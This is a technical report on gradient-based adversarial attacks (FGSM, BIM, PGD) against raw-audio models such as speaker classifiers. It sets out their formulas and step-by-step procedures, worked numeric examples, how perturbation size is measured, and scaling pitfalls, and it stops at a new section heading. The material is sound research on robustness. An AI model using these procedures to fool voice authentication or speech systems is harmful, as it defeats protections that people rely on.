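# FGSM, BIM and PGD on Raw Audio: How Large the Changes Are, Whether People Hear Them, and What Spectrograms Show

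## How FGSM, BIM and PGD change a raw audio signal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers first studied them in images and later in audio, where the target may be a program that recognises a speaker, transcribes speech or labels a sound. Three common ways of computing the alteration are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). All three use the model's internals to decide whether to raise or lower each number in the recording, and they limit how far any number can change. They differ in how many steps they take and where they start. None of them models human hearing, so it takes experiments to find out whether listeners notice the changes.

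### Sound as a list of numbers

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. A converter measures the amplitude of a microphone's electrical signal at regular intervals, and each measurement is called a sample. Machine-learning papers often use "sample" for a whole recording, but here it always means a single number. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second, typically 8,000, 16,000 or 44,100. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2017) used six-second recordings at 16,000 samples per second, so their models received 96,000 numbers at a time.

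Audio files commonly store each sample as a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Software usually divides by 32,768, so samples range from −1 to 1, with silence at 0. Full scale, the largest amplitude the format can hold, is then 1. The smallest change a 16-bit file can store is 1/32,768, or about 0.00003, so a change of 0.002 is about 66 of these steps.

The scale matters when comparing papers. Gong and Poellabauer scaled their audio from 0 to 1, a range half as wide as the one used here. If they mapped the full audio range to that scale, a change of 0.02 in their units is 0.04 in this report's.

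Habits from image research mislead here because audio has no equivalent of the fairly settled viewing size at which people judge changes to a picture. Listeners set their own playback volume, so a change that nobody hears from a quiet laptop may be obvious through headphones turned up.

### The loss and its gradient

Take a model that decides which of 40 people is speaking. It turns a recording into 40 probabilities, one per person. The loss is a single number for how badly the model did, and the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer:

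L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the recording and y is the true speaker. The loss is 0.11 if the model gives the true speaker a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording to raise the loss.

The attacker does this with the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording. The gradient contains one number per sample, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that sample alone increased slightly. If the number is negative, the loss would fall, so the attacker should decrease that sample instead. For a recording of 96,000 samples, backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all 96,000 numbers in one backward pass. The attacker needs full access to the model to do this, which the literature calls a white-box setting.

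Many speech models start with a front end that turns the waveform into a log-Mel spectrogram. The front end cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy at each frequency in each frame, pools the frequencies into bands spaced roughly to match human hearing (the Mel scale), and takes logarithms. Each step has a derivative, so the chain rule can carry the gradient back through the spectrogram to the waveform. Because the frames overlap, one sample contributes to several of them, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions from those frames.

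Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, built their speaker classifier this way, with a fixed log-Mel front end that has no trainable parameters but lets gradients pass through. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, did the same with 80 Mel bands. In both studies, the model takes a spectrogram as input, but the attack changes the audio samples.

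The older approach was to alter the acoustic features and then rebuild the audio from them. Gong and Poellabauer objected that rebuilding itself distorts the audio. One common set of features reduces a frame of 160 to 320 samples to 13 to 39 numbers, and the lost information cannot be recovered. When they reproduced an attack of this type, rebuilding the audio without any adversarial change distorted it as much as their own method did at a limit of 0.101 on their scale.

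Gong and Poellabauer first tried to attack a recurrent network, which processes a recording in time order and carries information forward from earlier steps. The gradient shrank as it passed back through those steps and was close to zero for roughly the first 60,000 samples, which made it of little use there. They instead computed the attack on a convolutional network without the recurrent part, then tested the resulting audio on both networks.

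### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for images while working at Google. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x′ is the attacked recording, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and ε (epsilon) is the limit, the largest change allowed to any single sample. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if it is exactly zero. On audio the procedure runs as follows.

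1. Feed the original recording to the model and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss at every sample.
3. Throw away the size of each gradient and keep its sign.
4. Add ε to every sample with a positive sign and subtract ε from every sample with a negative one.
5. Pull any sample that has left the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest end of it.

The formula omits the last step, but a valid recording requires it. *CleverHans*, a software library for such attacks, offers it as an option, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

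Discarding the gradient sizes is the right choice under a per-sample limit if the loss changes linearly. Each sample may move by up to ε regardless of the others, so each should move the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, this changes the output by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the length of the input even when the limit stays the same. For 96,000 samples and a limit of 0.001, the output changes by 96 times the average weight size. An attacker changing only one sample of average weight would have to move it by 96 to get the same effect, but sample values only go up to 1.

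Random noise of the same size changes the model's output far less, because the effects of individual samples mostly cancel. If all the weights are about equally large, random signs typically produce a total effect proportional to the square root of n, which for 96,000 samples is about 310 times smaller than the effect of aligned signs. A change too small to affect the model's answer as random noise can therefore change that answer when the signs are aligned.

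In 2017, Gong and Poellabauer applied the method to raw waveforms in an early audio attack that caused models to misclassify speakers' emotion, gender and identity.

### BIM: many small steps with clipping

FGSM is exact for a linear model and a guess for anything else. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the obvious refinement, which is to take a small step, look at the gradient again, and repeat:

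x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The step size α (alpha) is how far each sample moves in one step. The clip function keeps each sample within ε of its original value. It sets any sample above the original value plus ε to that upper limit, and any sample below the original value minus ε to that lower limit. In the original formula, the clip function also keeps the result within the valid range of the data.

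1. Start from the original recording.
2. Compute the gradient at the current version of the recording.
3. Move every sample by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip every sample to within ε of its original value, and to the range from −1 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is done.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. For a limit of ε levels, their rule of thumb for the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for a limit of 8 and 20 for a limit of 16, a few more than needed to reach the limit.

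### PGD: a random start, projection and restarts

Projected gradient descent is a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, much older than adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack of the field. The word "descent" in the name is confusing, since the attacker wants the loss to climb; climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With a per-sample limit, the attack is

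x₀ = x + u, where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection: replace a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it.

1. Draw a random change between −ε and ε for every sample and add it to the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current version.
3. Move every sample by α in the direction of its sign.
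4. Project the result back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 the chosen number of times.
6. Optionally, start again from a new random point, and at the end keep the version with the highest loss.

When the limit applies to each sample separately, clipping produces the nearest allowed point, so the projection in PGD and the clipping in BIM are the same operation. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) makes this point, but some papers present the two as alternatives. For example, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes PGD as projecting "instead of clipping". With a per-sample limit, PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, which makes restarts possible.

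Restarting PGD from different random points guards against an unlucky starting point. Restarts help more when the final loss varies widely between runs, but on image classifiers Mądry and colleagues found surprisingly little variation. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers.

### The three methods on four samples

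A recording of four samples is enough to show how the three methods work. In this example, the limit is 0.003 and the step size is 0.001. The gradients below are invented, and two of them change sign once the sample has moved far enough. This is a simplified but reasonable picture of networks built from piecewise linear units.

| Sample | Original value | Change in loss for each +0.001 |
|---|---|---|
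| 1 | 0.100 | +0.3 everywhere |
| 2 | −0.200 | −0.2 everywhere |
| 3 | 0.050 | +0.1 above a change of −0.001, −0.4 below it |
| 4 | 0.300 | +0.2 below a change of +0.0015, −0.4 above it |

The loss starts at 0.5, meaning that the model gives the right answer a probability of 61%.

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original signal. The gradient's signs are +, −, +, +, so the attacked samples are 0.103, −0.203, 0.053 and 0.303. The loss ends at 2.0, and the right answer has a probability of 14%. The loss would have reached 2.9 if the slopes had stayed constant, but the change to sample 4 raised the loss only for the first half of the step, then lowered it by more in the second half.

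The next table shows five steps of BIM and of one PGD run. Changes are in thousandths, so the limit is 3 and each step moves a sample by 1. The random start for PGD is also invented.

| Step | BIM: changes to samples 1 to 4 | Loss | PGD: changes to samples 1 to 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −1.6, 0.7, −2.2, 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1.30 | −0.6, −0.3, −3, 1.4 | 1.36 |
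| 2 | 2, −2, 2, 2 | 1.80 | 0.4, −1.3, −3, 2.4 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 3, −3, 3, 1 | 2.50 | 1.4, −2.3, −3, 1.4 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 3, −3, 3, 2 | 2.40 | 2.4, −3, −3, 2.4 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 3, −3, 3, 1 | 2.50 | 3, −3, −3, 1.4 | 2.98 |

BIM's first step changes each sample in the same direction as FGSM, but by a smaller amount. At the third step, the gradient for sample 4 has changed sign, so BIM moves that sample back. The fourth step would bring the total changes to samples 1, 2 and 3 to 0.004, −0.004 and 0.004, but clipping returns them to the limit of ±0.003. Sample 4 keeps moving back and forth across its peak because a step of 0.001 is too coarse to land on it. The final samples are 0.103, −0.203, 0.053 and 0.301, and the probability of the right answer falls to 8%.

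PGD's random start happens to lower the loss below that of the original recording. But it also puts sample 3 on the far side of a dip in the loss, where following the gradient leads to a change of −0.003 and a larger increase in loss. FGSM and BIM could not find that increase because they start from the original value, where the gradient for sample 3 points the other way. The PGD run ends with sample values of 0.103, −0.203, 0.047 and 0.3014, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 5%.

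From a different random start, with changes of 0.9, −1.2, 0.6 and −0.3, the same five steps end at 3, −3, 3 and 0.7. The loss is 2.44, slightly below BIM's. An attacker who ran both starts would keep the result from the first, which has the higher loss.

The example also shows that attacks with the same limit can change the signal by different amounts. FGSM moved all four samples by the full 0.003, while BIM and PGD moved sample 4 by less, which affects any measure of the perturbation's total size.

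### Why small steps usually raise the loss more

FGSM computes the gradient once and uses its signs for the whole distance to the limit. If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the signs stay accurate and further steps add little. Mądry and colleagues observed this on images at small limits, where FGSM often finds changes close to those of PGD. As the limit grows, the loss curves more over the distance, more of the original signs become wrong, and an attack that recomputes the gradient after each step does better. On a ten-category image classifier that they had trained to resist PGD, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

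The advantage requires more computing time. FGSM computes one gradient per recording, while Joshi and colleagues ran PGD for up to 100 steps with 10 random restarts, or up to 1,000 gradients per recording.

It also depends on the steps being small. Jati and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both set α to a fifth of ε, so a sample needs five steps to get from its original value to the limit and can change direction on the way. Other studies have been less careful. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM and PGD at a limit of 0.01 but also gives PGD a step of 0.01. Without a random start, the first step of such a run is FGSM, and from then on each sample can only differ from its original value by −0.01, 0 or +0.01.

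In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) went further, attacking models that judge emotion in music with BIM steps of 0.002, twice the limit of 0.001. Each step therefore moves every value to one edge of the allowed range or the other. Such an attack can still beat FGSM because it can move individual values to the opposite edge when their gradients change sign, but it cannot stop between the edges, where the best value for sample 4 lay.

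### One name, several methods

Papers use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently, partly because of how Mądry and colleagues describe PGD. They call the repeated form of FGSM "essentially" projected gradient descent, but their formula has no random start, and they mention a random start only when describing their experiments. Several audio papers copied the formula. Jati and colleagues define PGD this way and never mention BIM. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) both describe PGD as FGSM repeated with a small step and clipping.

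Joshi and colleagues state that BIM is equivalent to PGD with a per-sample limit. They treat PGD as a wider family that also covers other kinds of limit, with random starts optional. In the same year, however, several of the same researchers distinguished the two by their starting point. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) defines iterative FGSM, its name for BIM, as PGD that starts from zero. Hoedt and colleagues also name the starting point as one of the main differences, as does *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data. *TabAttackBench* adds that a random start helps an attack escape local optima.

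PGD and iterative FGSM leave only slightly different traces in the sound. Villalba and colleagues trained a network to identify which algorithm had produced an attacked recording. For attacks against a speaker classifier, the network recognised FGSM 94% of the time, but it mistook about one in eight PGD recordings for iterative FGSM and about one in nine iterative FGSM recordings for PGD.

In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), I-FGSM and PGD both start from zero, but I-FGSM steps along the sign of the gradient and PGD steps along the raw gradient. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a PGD formula that starts from the original recording, an attack whose older name is BIM.

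The limit on the change can also cause confusion, because studies define it differently. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses PGD with a cap on the total energy of the change across the recording, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) limits its attacks by the strength of the speech relative to the change. Under either limit, one sample can change a lot if others change little, so projection can't be done by clipping each sample. An epsilon from such a study therefore does not measure the largest change to any one sample.

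From here on, FGSM means one sign step of size ε, BIM means repeated sign steps from the original recording, and PGD means the same repeated steps from a random start. All three limit the change to each sample. Where a study uses a label differently, this report gives the study's label and describes what the attack did. For example, Gong and Poellabauer refer to FGSM but applied it twice to each recording, so their waveform attack is a two-step BIM under these definitions.

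## One second of speech attacked three ways: measuring the change

This example uses one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second and an attack limit of 0.002. The recording and perturbations are invented, so the figures below are not measurements of a real attack. They illustrate how changing the method affects each measure of size when the limit stays the same.

The speech has a root mean square (RMS) of 0.05. The RMS is the square root of the average squared sample, and it is the usual measure of a signal's strength. Engineers compare strengths in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude and 6 dB is roughly a factor of 2. An RMS of 0.05 is 26 dB below full scale.

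### Six measures of the same change

The perturbation is the attacked recording minus the original, sample by sample. If δᵢ is the change to sample i and n is the number of samples, the common measures are:

- Maximum change = max |δᵢ|
- Mean absolute perturbation = (1/n) · Σ|δᵢ|
- RMS of the perturbation = √((1/n) · Σδᵢ²)
- L1 norm = Σ|δᵢ|
- L2 norm = √(Σδᵢ²)
- Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the original / RMS of the perturbation)

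The attacker's limit caps only the largest change. The mean absolute perturbation is the average size of the changes. The RMS squares the changes before averaging them, which gives large changes more weight, so it is never smaller than the mean absolute perturbation.

The L1 and L2 norms are computed from sums over all samples, so they grow with the length of the recording. The same FGSM attack has twice the L1 norm and 1.41 times the L2 norm on two seconds of speech as on one second, although no sample has changed by more. Villalba and colleagues ran PGD with L1 and L2 limits as well as per-sample ones. To make recordings of different lengths comparable, they divided the L1 norm by n, which gives the mean absolute perturbation, and the L2 norm by √n, which gives the RMS.

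SNR is the only one of the six measures that depends on the original recording. The "noise" is the perturbation, so a higher SNR means a weaker perturbation relative to the speech. If the speaker had stood far enough from the microphone to lower the speech's RMS to 0.005, an FGSM perturbation of 0.002 would be just as large, but the SNR would drop from 28 dB to 8 dB. An attacker who uses one limit for a whole dataset therefore produces a wide range of SNRs.

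Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, consider SNR a more natural measure for audio than a norm, and show that an attacker can achieve a chosen SNR by setting the right L2 limit. That limit is the L2 norm of the recording divided by 10^(SNR/20), which follows from the definitions of SNR and the L2 norm. The invented recording has an L2 norm of 6.32, so an SNR of 20 dB corresponds to an L2 limit of 0.632. A quieter recording needs a smaller limit for the same SNR.

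Some evaluations set the attacker's budget this way from the start. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of reference results for testing speech recognisers, includes a PGD attack with a budget of 20 dB and no per-sample limit in its listed settings. On the invented recording, that budget allows a perturbation with an RMS of 0.005, two and a half times the most FGSM can reach with a per-sample limit of 0.002. It would also allow a single sample to change by 0.632 if all the others stayed the same.

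Other papers compare peaks, using a measure that Vadillo and Santana (2020) describe in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* as common in attacks on speech recognition. It subtracts the largest original sample from the largest change, both in decibels. Lower values mean a weaker perturbation, the reverse of SNR. Vadillo and Santana say that papers using this measure treat anything below −32 dB as acceptable, and they add a version that replaces both peaks with mean absolute values.

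The choice between peaks and means can decide whether a change passes the −32 dB threshold. Suppose the loudest sample in the invented recording is 0.3 and its mean absolute value is 0.035, which is plausible for speech with an RMS of 0.05. A change of 0.002 to every sample then scores −43.5 dB by peaks, which passes, and −24.9 dB by means, which fails. The peak measure also can't distinguish the three attacks, because a single sample changed by the full limit determines its value.

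### The three attacks at a limit of 0.002

FGSM moves every sample up or down by exactly 0.002, so the perturbation's maximum absolute value, mean absolute value and RMS are all 0.002. The speech's RMS is 25 times as large, which gives an SNR of 28.0 dB.

BIM leaves some samples short of the limit, as it did with sample 4 in the four-sample example. How many depends on the model and the recording. If 60% of the samples end at the limit of 0.002 and the sizes of the other changes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, averaging 0.001, the mean absolute perturbation is 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0016. The average squared change is then 0.6 × 0.002² + 0.4 × 0.002²/3, because the squares of values spread evenly from 0 to a limit average a third of the limit squared. The square root of this average is 0.00171.

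PGD's random start changes the signal before the attack uses the model's gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on images, picks the start so that every change within the limit is equally likely. If the start is picked the same way here, it alone has a mean absolute perturbation of 0.001 and an RMS of 0.00115.

| Measure | FGSM | BIM, as assumed | PGD, random start only |
|---|---|---|---|
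| Maximum change | 0.002 | 0.002 | just under 0.002 |
| Mean absolute perturbation | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| RMS | 0.002 | 0.00171 | 0.00115 |
| L1 norm | 32 | 25.6 | 16 |
| L2 norm | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.146 |
| SNR | 28.0 dB | 29.3 dB | 32.7 dB |

PGD's later steps push samples from their random positions toward the limit, so the finished audio usually has a lower SNR than the randomly perturbed audio it started from.

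When a paper reports only the limit and the mean absolute perturbation, a reader can still estimate the SNR fairly closely. With a limit of 0.002 and a mean of 0.0016, the perturbation's RMS ranges from 0.0016, if every sample changes by the same amount, to 0.00179, if 80% of the samples change by the full limit and the rest stay unchanged. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, the SNR is therefore between 28.9 and 29.9 dB.

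### FGSM makes the largest change the limit allows

No attack can change a sample by more than ε, so neither the mean absolute perturbation nor the RMS can exceed ε. FGSM reaches both maximums because it changes every sample by ε. BIM and PGD reach them only if all their samples also end at the limit, so at the same ε, FGSM will almost always have the lowest SNR, whatever the model or recording. A smaller average perturbation for BIM or PGD is therefore not evidence that they sound better.

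Without a random start, FGSM's perturbation has an L2 norm of √n · ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) prove in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that starting from a random point before the single step lowers the expected L2 norm, except at a step size of 2ε, where the two are equal.

Their experiments suggest that size alone can account for much of the difference between attacks. They trained image classifiers on attacked images, a standard way to make a model resist attacks, and then tested them with a strong PGD attack. Training with plain FGSM at a limit of 8/255 gave 36.4% accuracy under that attack, and adding a random start raised it to 45.6%. Plain FGSM reached 45.4% without a random start when they reduced its step to 7/255 to match the size of the randomised version.

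Andriushchenko and Flammarion also took the perturbations from ten-step PGD and moved every value out to the limit before training on them. The resulting models did as well as those trained on ordinary PGD (50.6% against 50.5%). An attacker could do the same to audio, and PGD would then have exactly the same mean, RMS and SNR as FGSM. The attacker would have to test the attack again, because a model may respond differently to one recording than these classifiers did on average.

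An experimenter must make the two attacks' changes equally strong to test whether BIM's pattern is harder to hear than FGSM's. On the invented recording, running FGSM at a limit of 0.00171 gives both an SNR of 29.3 dB. FGSM may fool the model less often at this lower limit, which would be an advantage of BIM, but a separate one from being harder to hear at equal strength.

FGSM changes every sample by the maximum, ε, with two exceptions. The first is a sample within ε of full scale, where clipping can reduce the change. This can't happen in the invented recording, whose loudest sample is 0.3. The second is a sample whose gradient is exactly zero, which FGSM doesn't change. Suppose the model's output depends only on the first half second. FGSM then changes half the samples, for a mean absolute perturbation of 0.001 and an SNR of 31.0 dB. PGD's random start also changes the second half, and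 no later step removes those changes. If PGD also brings the first half to the limit, its mean absolute perturbation is 0.0015 and its SNR is 29.7 dB. PGD's change is then larger than FGSM's, but the extra change doesn't affect the model's output.

### How steps and stopping rules change the average

BIM and PGD have no typical size at a given limit, because the experimenter's settings partly decide it. The simplest case is a model whose gradient signs never change during the attack. Each BIM step then adds α to every change until it reaches the limit. For PGD, several small steps in the same direction add up to one large step, so the formula in Andriushchenko and Flammarion gives the RMS after a total distance s, up to 2ε:

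RMS² = ε²/3 + s²/2 − s³/(6ε)

With steps of 0.0004, a fifth of the limit, the two attacks develop like this on the invented recording:

| Steps taken | BIM: mean absolute perturbation | BIM: SNR | PGD: mean absolute perturbation | PGD: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no perturbation | 0.00100 | 32.7 dB |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 41.9 dB | 0.00102 | 32.5 dB |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 35.9 dB | 0.00108 | 31.9 dB |
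| 5 | 0.0020 | 28.0 dB | 0.00150 | 29.7 dB |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 28.0 dB | 0.00200 | 28.0 dB |

BIM needs five steps to put every sample at the limit. PGD needs up to ten, because a sample that starts at one end of the allowed range may have to cross to the other. After five steps PGD's change is 1.7 dB quieter than BIM's, and after ten the two are equally loud. In practice some gradient signs change between steps, so both changes usually end up somewhat smaller than these figures.

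The table also shows the effect of stopping as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If two BIM steps are enough, the perturbation is 0.0008, nearly 8 dB below the limit. PGD gains much less from stopping early because its random start perturbs the audio before the first step. If one step is enough for both attacks, PGD's perturbation is more than 9 dB stronger than BIM's. An attacker can do something similar with FGSM by trying a series of rising limits and keeping the first that works. By contrast, the PGD code in CleverHans runs the number of steps the user asks for and uses a random start by default. Comparing an attack that stops early with one that runs to the end mostly measures the effect of the stopping rule.

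Too small a step has a similar effect. Ten BIM steps of 0.0001 can't move any sample by more than 0.001, so the SNR can't fall below 34 dB even though the stated limit is 0.002. The shortfall is worse when gradient signs keep changing, because steps in opposite directions cancel. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes kept perturbations well below the limit on image models.

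Its solution was to treat each value as a random walk, moving up or down with equal chance at every step. The paper calls this assumption "almost certainly quite false" but useful for a rough estimate. After T steps of size α, a typical value has moved by about α√T, and the one that has moved furthest, out of n values, by several times that. For 16,000 samples, 100 steps and a limit of 0.002, the paper's formula gives a step of about 0.0001, which includes doubling the step for safety. That is enough for the largest changes to reach the limit, but a typical sample would move by only about 0.001, and the SNR would be around 34 dB. So a paper can correctly report that its attack reached the limit even though the average change was only about half the limit.

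The SNR also depends on how an attack brings the perturbation back within the limit. The formula in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* shrinks the entire perturbation in proportion if any value exceeds the limit, whereas clipping reduces only the values that exceed it. If one sample has changed by 0.0025 and all the others by 0.001, clipping leaves the others at 0.001. Shrinking everything reduces them to 0.0008, so that one sample makes the SNR almost 2 dB higher than it would be with clipping.

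Villalba and colleagues set the number of steps differently for the two iterative attacks. They ran BIM (iterative FGSM) for 1.25 · ε/α steps, a quarter more than a sample needs to reach the limit. A sample can end at the limit only if no more than a tenth of its steps move it away from that limit. For PGD they picked a random number of steps between 10 and 100, whatever the step size. With a limit of 0.002 and a step of 0.00001, BIM would take 250 steps, while PGD would take at most 100 and move each sample no more than 0.001 from its random starting point.

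They then kept only the attacks that made the model's output wrong. That was reasonable for training a detector, but it affects any average over the remaining attacks, because weak perturbations fail more often and are dropped. In their speaker-classification test set, 3,475 successful attacks had an SNR of about 40 dB, 1,738 about 50 dB, and only 316 about 60 dB.

### What averages hide

A signed average is nearly useless for measuring the change because increases and decreases cancel. If FGSM raises 8,000 samples by 0.002 and lowers the other 8,000 by the same amount, the average change is zero, even though every sample has moved as far as the limit allows. The mean absolute perturbation avoids this by taking absolute values, and the RMS avoids it by squaring.

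These measures also don't depend on the order of the changes, which largely determines how a perturbation sounds. Adding 0.002 to every sample gives the same maximum, mean absolute perturbation, RMS and SNR as FGSM, but a constant offset is silent apart from a possible click where the recording starts or stops. FGSM moves samples up or down in a pattern that depends on the model, which can produce an audible hiss or buzz. Telling the two apart requires listening, or a picture of the frequencies such as a spectrogram.

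Averages over a whole recording also don't show when the perturbation is strong relative to the original audio. Suppose half of the invented clip is a pause with faint background noise at an RMS of 0.001. The speech in the other half must then have an RMS of 0.0707 to keep the overall RMS at 0.05. FGSM changes every sample by 0.002 in both halves.

| Part of the clip | RMS of the original | RMS of the perturbation | SNR |
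|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.0707 | 0.002 | 31.0 dB |
| Pause | 0.001 | 0.002 | −6.0 dB |
| Whole clip | 0.05 | 0.002 | 28.0 dB |

In the pause, the perturbation is twice as strong as the recording itself. If the two are uncorrelated, the attack makes the pause about 7 dB louder and the speech less than 0.01 dB louder. The whole-clip figure of 28 dB doesn't reflect this difference because almost all the original's energy is in the speech. The pause also has the least other sound to cover the change.

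The length of a pause can also change the overall SNR, even when the speech stays the same. Adding a second of near silence to the original one-second recording and attacking all of it at the same limit doubles the perturbation's energy but barely raises the recording's, so the SNR falls from 28 to 25 dB.

Vadillo and Santana found the same contrast in real recordings of one-second spoken commands. They used universal perturbations, each computed in advance and added to many recordings. They built these with DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change to move an input across the model's decision boundary, so their figures do not measure FGSM, BIM or PGD.

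The change, measured by its peak over the whole clip, averaged below −40 dB for every command, and about 90% or more of the clips were below the −32 dB threshold. Clips of silence, which the model treats as a separate class, averaged −29.5 dB. Vadillo and Santana then split each clip of a command into a vocal part, the continuous stretch that holds 95% of its energy, and a background part. The change in the vocal part was still below the threshold in almost all clips. The change in the background part, by the mean-based measure, was above the threshold in the great majority of clips and above −20 dB in about half.

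SNR can also greatly overstate how audible a change is. Multiplying every sample of a recording by −1 flips its polarity, so the loudspeaker moves inward where it used to move outward, but the recording sounds the same. The difference between the two versions is twice the original signal. For the invented recording, that difference has an RMS of 0.1 and the SNR is −6 dB. By this measure, an inaudible change is 50 times as strong as the FGSM attack. SNR compares two lists of numbers position by position, which isn't how people hear recordings, so neither a low nor a high SNR proves whether a change is audible.

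### Saving the attack as a 16-bit file

Attack software usually computes with fractions much finer than a 16-bit file can store, so saving the result rounds every sample to a whole number. If the original came from a 16-bit file, its samples were already whole numbers, and a change of 0.002, or 65.5 steps, rounds to 66 steps, or 0.00201. The saved attack therefore exceeds its limit by a negligible amount.

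Rounding matters at much smaller limits. Any change under half a step, about 0.000015, disappears on saving. Rounding enlarges changes just above that size. At a limit of 0.00002, FGSM moves every sample by 0.66 of a step, which becomes a full step on saving, 53% more than the limit. A PGD random start at the same limit would lose about three quarters of its changes, because they are under half a step. These figures assume that the software rounds to the nearest whole number. Some programs drop the fraction, so even a tiny decrease in a positive sample becomes a full step.

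Villalba and colleagues drew their limits at random from 0.000003 to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. About 18% of these limits are below half a 16-bit step. Attacks that small can work only while the software keeps the recording in a finer format, or if the original samples were not whole numbers.

### When a limit of 0.2 is smaller than 0.002

The numerical value of a limit on the change depends on the scale of the samples, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) also notes for images. The two common scales in audio, 16-bit integers and decimals from -1 to 1, differ by a factor of 32,768, or 90 dB.

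The audio notebook of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, shows how easily this can mislead. It runs PGD on a network that recognises spoken digits from the waveform. With a limit of 0.2, the network classifies a "one" as a "nine". With a limit of 0.5, it classifies a "five" as a "six" and an "eight" as a "three". According to the notebook, there is almost no audible difference in the first clip. That would be very surprising on a scale from −1 to 1, where an FGSM perturbation of 0.2 would be four times as strong as the invented speech, with an SNR of −12 dB.

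But the notebook allows sample values from −32,768 to 32,767, and it reads its files with a function named load_wav. PyTorch's *torchaudio.backend*, the documentation of a slightly later version of the same audio library, explains that in the older backends this function returns 16-bit values without scaling them to the range from −1 to 1. So the limit of 0.2 is a fifth of one integer step, or 0.000006 on the scale from −1 to 1. An FGSM perturbation of that size would have an SNR of 78 dB on the invented recording. The lack of an audible difference is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether people would hear attacks at a limit such as 0.002, which is more than 300 times as large.

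Saving the attacked clip to 16 bits with ordinary rounding would erase many of the changes, but not all of them. Every change is under half a step, so rounding erases it wherever the original sample is a whole number. This includes all the zeros that the notebook adds to fill each clip up to 8,000 samples. The speech samples can fall between whole numbers, because the notebook first converts the recordings from 48,000 to 8,000 samples per second. In the speech, a shift of 0.2 moves about one sample in five to the neighbouring integer, so the saved file would still differ from a saved copy of the original by single steps in scattered places. The notebook tests the attack only before saving, so whether the saved version would still fool the network is unknown.

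The same code can produce a very different attack with another version of the library. In the newer backend that PyTorch describes, load_wav works like the ordinary load function and returns samples between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to a fifth of full scale. Anyone who follows the notebook's instructions avoids this problem, because they call for an early version, 0.4.0.

The ordinary load function has a setting with a misleading name, "normalize", which is on by default. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchaudio.load*, it only converts the samples to floating-point numbers and does not adjust the volume. Quiet recordings stay quiet, so a fixed limit still gives them a lower SNR than loud ones.

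## Speaker identification and audio CAPTCHA experiments at equal limits

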